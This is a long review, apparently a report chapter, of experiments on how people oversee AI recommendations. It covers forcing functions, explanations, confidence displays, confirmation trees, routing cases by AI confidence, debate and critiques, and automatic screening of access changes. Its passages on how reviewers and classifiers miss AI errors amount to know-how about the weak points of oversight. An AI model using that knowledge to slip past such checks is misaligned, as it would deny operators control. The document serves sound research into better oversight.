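Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, popularized using "cognitive forcing functions" with AI advice. The term comes from medicine, where it covers checklists and pauses that interrupt a quick diagnosis. The researchers tested three designs on 199 people recruited online. In one, people gave their own answer before seeing the advice. In another, they waited 30 seconds for it, and in the third, they could click a button to see it.

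Participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested the right ingredient for three-quarters of the meals. Other participants either saw its suggestion immediately, with an explanation and sometimes a confidence figure, or had no AI. The table shows how often each group picked the right ingredient. The column for correct advice is calculated from the other two.

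| Design | All meals | AI wrong | AI right (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | 40% |
| Advice shown at once | 56% | 8% | 72% |
| Forcing designs | 57% | 27% | 67% |

The forcing designs reduced the share of people who chose the AI's ingredient when it was wrong from 64% to 48%. They also seem to have led to fewer correct answers when the AI was right, and overall accuracy hardly changed. People probably got a little better at telling good advice from bad, since the acceptance rates give a d′ of about 0.2 for advice shown at once and 0.5 for the forcing designs. These estimates are rough, partly because people chose from about ten ingredients. When the AI was wrong, people using the forcing designs still did much worse than people who had no AI.

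Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three forcing designs, but the designs would have different drawbacks at work. A 30-second wait before each of 100 permission prompts a day would take 50 minutes. Showing advice only on request saves that time, but an operator who is confidently wrong may never ask for it. Participants also found the forcing designs more complex. People who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, benefited more on average.

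Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research suggesting that forcing designs can make automation bias worse.

### Questions about an agent's plan

An interface can ask people a question about the advice instead of making them wait. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment on predicting diabetes in which explanations with guided reflection reduced overreliance and improved accuracy. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues tried such questions on AI plans similar to those a coding agent presents before it starts work (*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, 2026).

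In one study, 214 people received five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained an error, such as a missing step. One group answered questions about what the plan assumed, a second considered what would happen if a critical step changed, a third did both, and a fourth got no questions.

Ghosh and colleagues concluded that the questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively, but their two analyses conflict, so the experiment is poor evidence for adding such questions to permission prompts or plans. In the simpler analysis, the questions about assumptions significantly outperformed only the "what if" questions, and no version did significantly better than having no questions. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they rejected error-free plans. After the researchers adjusted for differences among people and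 tasks, participants who answered questions about assumptions had less than half the odds of assessing a plan correctly, compared with those who had no questions.

Participants who answered both kinds of question rated them more helpful than the other groups rated theirs, but did not perform significantly better. A company that chose its review screen by asking operators what helped could therefore give them more work without improving their decisions.

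### Explanations and the cost of checking

The best-known evidence against explanations comes from Bansal and colleagues. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports that explanations in their work made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Guo and colleagues later reanalyzed the law school admission questions from that work. Vasconcelos and colleagues got more hopeful results in five studies with 731 people. According to *AI Watchdog*, explanations in those studies reduced overreliance, but only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone.

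These findings are compatible if people read an explanation only when it saves them work. Suppose an operator has 60 recommendations to review, and checking each one means searching the logs for ten minutes. Checking them all would take ten hours, so the operator will probably accept most of them unchecked. If the screen shows the relevant log entry, and each check takes 20 seconds, checking all 60 takes 20 minutes. A paragraph explaining that the user "no longer needs this role" wouldn't shorten the search.

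People may also benefit from explanations that leave some of the work to them. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two studies, one with 264 people finding the shortest route through a network and one with 210 people correcting text. Partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more, possibly because they made the answer easy to check in both tasks. The reported result covers only overreliance, so people may also have rejected more correct suggestions.

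Details about how an AI reached its answer can persuade people without helping them check it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tested this with 240 people who judged used-car prices. Some saw only the AI's overall verdict, while others also saw its separate verdicts based on the photograph and the specifications. Showing the separate verdicts raised acceptance of right advice from 70% to 75% and of wrong advice from 58% to 64%. People's ability to tell right advice from wrong, measured by d′, stayed at about 0.3.

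The effect came from cases when the two verdicts agreed, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement did not make the AI more likely to be right. When the verdicts disagreed, people gave the AI's advice no more weight than if they had seen only the overall verdict. An access review that displays "job title: keep" beside "sign-in history: keep" could persuade reviewers in the same way, even if the same model produced both judgments.

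### Confidence displays

A confidence display shows how sure the AI is, using a percentage, bar or label. Like the "sure" and "unsure" labels in the earlier example, it helps only if it separates right answers from wrong ones. *First Impressions* cites research in which a confidence score made people's trust better calibrated when they estimated house prices. The finding concerns trust, so it does not show that people caught more errors.

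In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people who saw a confidence figure whenever the AI was uncertain did not perform significantly better than people who saw only an explanation. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites other work in which people became better at telling right advice from wrong after learning how likely an answer was to be correct, or which kinds of cases the AI tended to handle well.

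Another label on the screen can influence people more than the confidence score does. In a study by Fogliato and colleagues, radiologists could see the AI's confidence in every finding, and a red triangle marked those scored at 60% or higher. Radiologists who saw the AI's output immediately reported 48% of the findings scored between 60% and 65%, but only 20% of those scored between 55% and 59%. A few points of confidence hardly justify such a large gap. An operator who sees "approve, 61%" might similarly respond to the word "approve" and treat the recommendation much like one marked 99%.

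### Different support for different tasks

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) first separated the effect of an AI's answer from that of its explanation. They asked 27 students to solve visual puzzles by choosing the picture that completed a pattern. For each puzzle, the students answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw either a written explanation or a heatmap of the parts of the picture that had influenced the AI. They could revise their answer at each stage.

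Students' accuracy rose from 37% to 50% after they saw the AI's answer, and was 49% after they saw the explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation, from 3.6 to 3.8 out of 5. The explanation did not help them find mistakes, since they were right 34% of the time both before and after it when the AI was wrong.

In two more experiments, with 100 and 80 students, each student saw one kind of support. The AI was right about six of every ten questions, and students earned money for each correct answer. The table shows how often they accepted the AI's right answers and corrected its wrong ones.

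| Task and support | Accepted right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles: written AI explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Visual puzzles: probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Law school questions: answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Law school questions: written AI explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Law school questions: expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
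| Law school questions: probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the visual puzzles, the differences between kinds of support could be due to chance. On the law school questions, students who saw the AI's written explanations were significantly more accurate than every other group, and more accurate than the AI (60%). They accepted more of the AI's right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones, which more trust alone would not produce. The evidence for the corrections is a little uncertain because the paper gives identical test statistics for corrections and overall accuracy, and one set may be a copying error.

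One possible reason is that a reader can compare a written argument with a written question line by line, but has to translate the argument into shapes to use it on a visual puzzle. But the experiments also used different AI models. The model for the law school questions often gave very high probabilities to its wrong answers, which would make any probability display misleading. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which difference mattered.

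Access requests resemble the law school questions if the operator has both the AI's reason and the text of the policy it relies on. Without the policy, the operator has nothing to compare the reason with. Even with the best support in these experiments, students left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

### Four explanation styles for security alerts

Rajhans (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, tested explanations on a task closer to access work. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students classified simulated alerts as real threats, harmless anomalies or false alarms. Each person saw four alerts with each style of explanation:

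- A confidence display showed how likely the AI's verdict was to be right.
- A written reason explained the verdict in two or three sentences.
- A "what if" explanation described what would change the verdict, such as the source address not being on a list of known threats.
- A combined version showed a confidence bar and let the user open a written reason.

| Explanation | Accuracy | Time per alert | Workload (0 to 100) | Changed first decision |
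|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 seconds | 37.5 | 12% |
| Written reason | 71% | 16.7 seconds | 42.1 | 18% |
| "What if" | 78% | 21.2 seconds | 58.3 | 19% |
| Combined | 82% | 19.1 seconds | 49.6 | 23% |

The combined and "what if" versions were both significantly more accurate than the confidence display or the written reason alone. The difference between the combined and "what if" versions could be due to chance. Rajhans reports that novices sometimes accepted written reasons uncritically, and that 42% of participants said they glanced at the confidence display but rarely inspected the details.

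The accuracy figures combine alerts where the AI was right with those where it was wrong, so a better score may only mean that people accepted more advice. Participants who changed their first decision may have changed it for better or worse. Rajhans's "trust calibration" measure comes from a questionnaire about trust, so it does not show whether that trust was justified.

The study was small, and every group received some explanation. Rajhans was its only author and worked for Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software. The "what if" format still seems promising for access reviews, because an explanation such as "this would be a denial if the user had left the team" gives the operator one specific fact to check.

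### Readable summaries of access policies

Operators can't judge a proposed change if they don't understand what it would allow. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2026) tested a tool that summarizes the policies controlling access to cloud services. These policies are written in a structured computer format and can contain many overlapping rules that allow or deny access.

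Language models write fluent summaries of such policies but don't reliably work out what the policies permit. Vatsa and colleagues gave several models a policy and asked whether it would allow each of 20 requests, half of which it should have allowed. The reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were right only 59% to 68% of the time. Their explanations were much more consistent, so an operator who read one would have had little reason to suspect a problem. Newer models may do better.

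The researchers' tool therefore uses a language model only for the final wording. Ordinary software first works out a pattern that covers every file or other resource the policy allows access to. The language model shortens the pattern, and the software measures how closely the short version matches the original. If the match is too poor, the user sees the original pattern. This check was needed because, although the short version matched the original exactly for 497 of 546 Amazon policies, it had little or no overlap with the original for 27.

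Forty-one people, including graduate students and software engineers, then examined policies in their raw form and again with the tool. In one task, a single broad rule hidden among stricter ones gave access to every storage folder. In the other, participants compared two versions of a policy that looked different but allowed the same access.

| Question | Right with raw policy | Right with summary |
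|---|---|---|
| What does the policy allow? | 25 of 41 | 41 of 41 |
| Name something outside the intended folder that it allows | 29 of 41 | 35 of 41 |
| What access does the new version add? | 18 of 41 | 39 of 41 |
| What access does the new version remove? | 16 of 41 | 38 of 41 |

All the improvements except the one in the second row were statistically reliable. Participants also took less time and reported less mental effort. They always saw the raw policy first, so some of the improvement, especially in speed, must be due to practice. Vatsa and colleagues estimated that practice alone would have produced at most about 33 correct answers to any of the other three questions, but they based that estimate on just 12 people who had initially got one question wrong.

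The correct answer to both questions about the new version was "nothing". The questions therefore tested whether people raised false alarms, and a tool that always reported no change would have scored just as well. The experiment does not show how often the summary would help someone notice a dangerous permission that a new version had added. Participants did not judge any AI recommendations either, so the experiment is evidence only that people understood policies better, which should make wrong advice easier to spot.

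### Changing prompts and planted test cases

A prompt that changes its appearance might slow habituation. But if every prompt changes color or layout, the change draws as much attention to harmless commands as to dangerous ones. Changing only the prompts for risky actions would be more informative, for instance by making the user type the name of a database before deleting it. Typing the name could still become automatic for someone who deletes test databases all day. Kirwan and colleagues did not test any of these remedies with their brain scans.

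A company could also plant test cases, such as a fake request for excessive access, and tell operators immediately whether they answered correctly. If one real command in 1,000 is dangerous, a programmer who answers 100 prompts a day will see one about every ten days. Planting one test in every 100 prompts would add an example each day. The tests would also give operators feedback on wrong approvals, which they seldom get otherwise.

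The best evidence for planted cases comes from Becker and colleagues' visual search experiments, where the planted cases helped people find rare targets. They may help mainly by making people more willing to report a target, since rarity mostly affected response bias in Caruso and colleagues' analysis. This would help programmers who approve nearly everything, but it could also lead them to refuse more harmless commands, and a company would have to count those refusals to know whether the tests were worth it. The planted commands would also need to do no damage if approved, and to vary enough that programmers don't learn to recognize them.

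### One request on two screens

In this invented example, Dana has joined a company's billing team and needs to look up customers' invoices. An AI system proposes giving the role "Billing Operations" to the group "billing-support", which Dana belongs to. The poor screen shows this recommendation above two buttons, "Approve" and "Deny":

"Approve. Dana recently joined the billing team and needs this role to answer customers' questions. The change follows the team's access guide."

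Every sentence except the first could be true, and the operator cannot easily find out what is wrong with the recommendation. A better screen shows the same recommendation with four more items.

| Item | What the operator sees | Experimental support |
|---|---|---|
| Exact permissions added | Read invoices, change customers' bank details, export all customer records | Direct for understanding policies (Vatsa and colleagues), but untested with AI recommendations |
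| Who gains them | All 23 members of the group, including nine contractors, and anyone who joins later | None from these experiments |
| Source and its date | A link to the relevant passage of the access guide, last edited in May 2024 | Indirect: analysts used an AI's drafts more once they included screenshots of the evidence, but no one tested dates or error detection |
| How to undo the change | Remove the role from the group, though this won't recover exported records | Indirect: people who could correct their answers missed fewer rare objects in visual search |

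The operator can now see that Dana needs only the first permission and that 22 other people would also get all three. The old date is a reason to ask whether the guide still applies. The AI was right that Dana needs access but wrong about how much, so the better screen should also let the operator give permission to read invoices to Dana alone. With only "Approve" and "Deny", the operator would have to choose between too much access and none.

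The software should calculate the permissions and the list of people from the company's settings. If a language model wrote them from memory, the better screen would be longer than the poor one but no more reliable. The instructions for undoing the change also need to include their limits, because an operator who thinks every mistake is reversible may check less carefully.

To test the better screen, a company could show each version to a different group of operators, with a mix of right and wrong recommendations. It could also add the four items one at a time, because the whole screen might work even if one of them did nothing. The screen could become too long in practice. Dana's role has three permissions, but a real one may have hundreds, and an operator who has to scroll through them all may go back to reading only the recommendation.

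## Second opinions and automatic checks

Even with a better screen, one operator still has to judge the AI's recommendation. A company can also change who makes the decision. It can bring in another person when the operator and the AI disagree, or let software settle some cases without a person.

### The hybrid confirmation tree

The hybrid confirmation tree is a way to combine human and AI judgments on yes-or-no questions. It has three steps:

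1. An operator and an AI system each judge the case without seeing the other's answer.
2. If they agree, their answer stands.
3. If they disagree, another operator, the tiebreaker, judges the case and settles it.

The operators judge only the case, so they don't need to recognize bad advice. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time, each operator is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. In 100 cases, the operator and the AI are both right in 72 and both wrong in 2. They disagree in the other 26, and the tiebreaker gets 80% of those right, or 20.8. The final answer is right 92.8% of the time, which is better than the AI or an operator alone. If the operators were right less than 75% of the time, the tree would do worse than the AI alone.

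The gain is smaller when the operators and the AI get the same cases wrong. In the next table, the AI is still right 90% of the time and each operator 80%, but the operators make more of their mistakes on cases that the AI also gets wrong. The two operators' errors are otherwise unrelated.

| Operator's accuracy when the AI is wrong | Final answer right | Cases that need a tiebreaker | Cases where operator and AI agree on a wrong answer |
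|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (independent errors) | 92.8% | 26% | 2% |
| 60% | 90.8% | 22% | 4% |
| 40% | 89.4% | 18% | 6% |

In the last row, the tree is slightly less accurate than the AI alone. A company that counted only disagreements would think things were improving, because operators and the AI would agree more often and need fewer tiebreakers. This could happen if operators and the AI relied on the same outdated access guide.

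Berger and colleagues tested the tree on the same ten datasets that they used to measure how well people judge AI advice. They simulated it by combining the answers of people who had judged the cases without AI, then compared the results with the answers of people who had received AI advice. The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. When the advice came with an explanation, the tree did better in 11 of 16 comparisons and worse in three, all involving fake hotel reviews, which people working alone could hardly tell from real ones.

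The tree needed a tiebreaker in 22% to 49% of cases, so it took more labor than giving one person AI advice. Even the least accurate third of participants did 17 points better in the tree than with AI advice when the tiebreaker was highly accurate, but participants at every level did slightly worse when the tiebreaker was poor. A company would therefore do best to save its most skilled operators for breaking ties.

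The tree's advantage came entirely from cases where the AI was right.

| Cases where the first person and the AI disagreed | Final answer right with AI advice | Final answer right in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (21% of all cases) | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong (13% of all cases) | 80% | 47% |

Tiebreakers were less accurate when the AI was wrong, which suggests that some of the same cases were hard for both people and the AI. If everyone's errors had been independent, tiebreakers should have been about equally accurate in both rows.

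These averages imply that, in 100 cases, the tree rejected about eight fewer correct AI answers than people with advice did, but accepted about four more wrong ones. If all the answers had been recommendations to grant access, ordinary AI advice would have been the better design whenever a wrong grant did more than about twice as much harm as a wrong refusal. Accepting the AI's answer in every disagreement would have settled about as many cases correctly as the tree did, so the tree's average advantage over AI advice came from following the AI more often rather than from identifying its mistakes.

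The tree looks better as a replacement for several human reviewers. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) compared it with a majority vote among people on six datasets. The tree was up to 10 percentage points more accurate and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. A company that already requires several people to approve a sensitive role could therefore save some of their time, if they don't see one another's answers first.

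### Sending uncertain cases to people

The tree needs at least one person for every case. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky looked for the best way to divide cases between people and software. They asked 1,501 people to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true or false. Participants saw an AI's estimate of the probability that each statement was true, could search the web, and earned money for correct answers.

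Participants were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the AI's 73.3%, but they and the AI did well on different statements. When the AI gave a probability of 50%, participants were right 62% of the time. When the AI was confident, they would have done better to copy its answer. They also made less effort in those cases, spending about 40% less time on a statement when the AI gave a probability of 100% than when it gave 50%.

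People thus checked less when the AI was confident but still followed its advice too little. Agarwal and colleagues traced most of this under-response to people's overconfidence in their own information: 29% of the statements that participants called definitely false were true. They estimated that removing this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while getting people to weigh the AI's estimates properly would add only 0.1.

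Based on these results, the best policy was to let the AI decide alone wherever it was more accurate than a person who could see its estimate, which meant probabilities below 33% or above 69%. People would decide the cases in between. The researchers then tested this policy and four others on new participants.

| Who decided | Correct |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
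| People, with one of three broad estimates | 72.5% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people with its estimate | 74.9% |

Both arrangements that left confident cases to the AI were more accurate than the AI alone. The difference between the two arrangements could easily be due to chance, so showing people the AI's estimate in uncertain cases hardly helped. An operator learns very little from an estimate like "52% likely to need access".

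The policy assumes that the AI's confidence is calibrated. Agarwal and colleagues ensured this by adjusting the AI's raw scores to match the known answers. To do the same, a company would need past access decisions with known outcomes, but it often never learns which grants were wrong. Calibration can also fail for a particular group. If an AI is right about 95% of employees and 60% of contractors, using the overall figure of 90% for everyone would send too many contractors' requests through automatically.

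The cutoffs of 33% and 69% also treat all errors as equally bad. If a wrong grant does five times as much harm as a wrong refusal, as in the earlier payroll example, software should never grant access automatically when its confidence is below 83%. The company would then need separate cutoffs for automatic grants and refusals.

Better AI leaves less for people to do. The original experiment used GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Agarwal and colleagues estimated the effect of replacing it with GPT-5.6 Sol, which could search the web and was right about 86.4% of statements. The best policy would then send people 13.9% of statements instead of 45.5%, and human help would raise accuracy by only about 0.4 percentage points. These figures assume that people would respond to the new model's estimates as they did to the old one's.

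People may add more if they see evidence instead of a probability. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), an AI and paid raters checked 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini model. The AI alone was right 87.7% of the time. Accuracy rose to 89.3% when raters decided the 280 sentences the AI was least sure about, and to 91.3% when they also saw the AI's search results and quotations from its sources. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict made raters more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

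Some of the rise to 91.3% may have come from practice, because the raters who saw the evidence could have taken part in earlier rounds. In a later round with more practiced raters, the evidence no longer helped. Showing them the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than when they worked alone. A display that helps new operators could therefore make the same operators less accurate a few months later.

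### Advice from several AI systems

An operator can also ask more than one AI instead of asking another person. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) ran a judge-advisor experiment in which 260 people in Japan received advice from one, three or five AI systems. Each person made 50 predictions about strangers' incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether people at a speed-dating event wanted to meet again. The advisors were simple prediction models, each right 70% of the time, and a language model wrote their explanations.

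People made better predictions with three advisors than with one on two of the tasks. When predicting incomes, for example, they were right 73.7% of the time with three advisors and 70.6% with one. Five advisors were not reliably better than one on any task.

Whether the advisors agreed had a much larger effect than how many there were. The table shows how often people with three advisors gave up their own answer when the majority disagreed with it.

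| Task | All three AIs right | All three AIs wrong | Two of three right | Two of three wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 79% | 46% | 40% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 58% | 31% | 25% |
| Dating | 59% | 68% | 37% | 35% |

The AIs were right more often when they agreed, so people had good reason to give unanimous advice more weight. But participants followed unanimous wrong advice about as readily as unanimous right advice. Unanimity changed how readily they accepted advice (response bias) much more than how well they told right advice from wrong (discrimination). A single dissenting AI made them more cautious. Among people with five advisors, one dissenter was associated with a drop in the switch rate from 67% to 38% on reoffending and from 65% to 42% on dating.

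Tsuchiya and Baba attribute part of this pattern to pressure to conform, and some participants said they felt they had to go along with the majority. However, average ratings of pressure were below 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, and people who felt more pressure switched reliably more often in only one of the six groups with several standard AI advisors. Many participants may simply have counted votes. The researchers also gave the AIs faces, names and a conversational style in a test with another 88 people, but this did not change how often people followed them.

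An operator who relies on how many security products agree needs to know whether their recommendations are independent. Three products built on the same language model may share its mistakes. Showing where each recommendation came from would help the operator notice a shared model. The operator would also lose a useful warning if a dissenting recommendation were hidden to keep the screen simple.

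### Arguments and critiques for human judges

Two copies of an AI model can also debate by defending opposite answers, and a judge then picks one. The hope is that a judge who can't work out the answer can still notice when one side exposes a flaw in the other's case.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking 507 people about unfamiliar technologies. About half of them started with a mistaken belief. After participants read a debate, the share who chose the right answer rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. After they questioned a single AI that argued for one answer, with the wrong answer as likely as the right one, the share went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

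The debates helped, but the gain looks larger than it was. There were only two possible answers, so people who discarded their opinions and guessed would also have improved from 41.3% to about 50%. When the researchers combined participants' separate answers into group votes, weighting each vote by the person's confidence, the result was right 65.3% of the time. Group discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy. A company that wants several operators to judge a risky change may therefore gain more from collecting separate votes than from holding a meeting.

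Other experiments with human judges found less benefit. Jain and colleagues showed some raters two AI-written arguments, one saying that a sentence was accurate and one saying that it was not. These raters were no more accurate than raters without help. They may have ignored the arguments, since their accuracy was about the same whether the AI's own verdict was right or wrong.

Operators usually deal with an AI that is right most of the time, which makes checking harder. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 freelancers difficult questions about law, surgery and an invented language. Participants saw answers from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and learned that it was usually but not always correct. They then researched each question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of points to investigate that GPT-4 had written.

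Participants with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, so neither group did better than accepting every answer. Participants also became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after doing the research. Several said they had found nothing to contradict the AI and took this as support. An operator might make the same mistake by concluding that a permission is safe because the logs show no sign of danger, when the logs wouldn't show one anyway.

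The model's list was also a poor guide. Experts thought only 39% of its points on the wrongly answered questions would lead a non-expert toward the right answer. A useful critique has to name something the operator can check, such as "this role also lets the group export customer records".

### Critiques for model judges

Experiments with an AI judge test a different design, an automatic check with no operator. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal asked weaker models to decide whether stronger models had solved programming and logic problems. Adding a critic improved the judgments in three of five pairs of models, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening message rather than from further replies.

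The critic did not help when it was no better than the judge at spotting errors, or when the judge summarized the criticism without checking it. In one case, the critic pointed out that a program failed when the input was zero. The judge dismissed the objection by describing a safeguard the program did not contain.

Carro and colleagues also found mixed results with model judges. Debate raised accuracy from 85% to 90% for GPT-5.2 but lowered it from 72% to 48% for Gemma-3-4B, a small open model. A critique that helps a company's staff may not help its screening software, or vice versa, so the company would have to test it with both.

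### Screening routine changes automatically

Most access changes are routine, and an operator who has to approve all of them has little time for each. A company could let software screen every change and have people review only the few that would do serious, irreversible harm if they were wrong. At a hypothetical company that makes 1,000 access changes a week, reviewing each one for three minutes takes 50 hours. If software decides 980 of them, operators can spend half an hour on each of the other 20 and need only 10 hours.

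| Change | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Renew a current employee's access to the team's wiki | Software approves it |
| Extend a contractor's access beyond the end of the contract | Software refuses it, and the contractor can appeal to a person |
| Let a new service export all customer records | A person decides |

This policy selects changes for review based on their stakes as well as the AI's confidence. Suppose an AI is 99% sure about each of two changes, but a mistake would do 1 point of harm in the first and 1,000 in the second. The expected harm is then 0.01 points and 10 points. A reviewer who catches half of all mistakes would prevent 0.005 points of harm by reviewing the first change and 5 by reviewing the second. If a review has to prevent more than 0.1 points of harm to justify the reviewer's time, only the second change is worth reviewing. Fixed rules can identify many high-stakes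 changes, such as any that delete data, without relying on a language model to judge how serious they are.

The best evidence for screening is Anthropic's trial, in which a classifier blocked far more dangerous commands than people did. But a company would also have to count the useful changes its software blocks.

A serious weakness of this arrangement is that people and software can miss the same errors. If the software wrongly classifies a change as routine, the change doesn't reach the people who might have caught the mistake. Having people review every change would help only if they noticed different errors, and testers in Anthropic's trial caught few of the commands that the classifier missed. Randomly auditing automatic approvals takes less work, but it finds such errors only after the change has taken effect.

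Operators could also lose the skill they need for the difficult cases. Jain and colleagues found that raters who worked without AI were right 75.1% of the time in an early round and 82.7% in a later one, after more practice. Operators who see 20 changes a week instead of 1,000 would get much less practice. Berger and colleagues argue that the confirmation tree may protect skills because people keep making their own judgments. A company could get some of the same benefit by having operators judge a sample of routine changes before seeing the software's decision.

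Responsibility is also less clear when software decides. Berger and colleagues point out that a human expert can be legally and ethically accountable in a way that an algorithm can't, and that the European AI Act calls for human oversight of high-stakes uses. In the tree, at least one person has independently chosen every final answer, whereas with automatic approval no one has looked at the individual case. The company can make a named person responsible for the screening rules, but that person needs the authority to change the rules and regular reports of the errors they produce.

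It is harder to say whether people would stay alert. Suppose five of the 1,000 weekly changes are dangerous, and four of those five are among the 20 cases the software sends to people. Dangerous changes then make up 20% of what the operators see instead of 0.5%, which should make them easier to notice. But if the software blocks the obvious dangers itself, operators may go months without seeing one, and the company would need to plant test cases to keep them alert.
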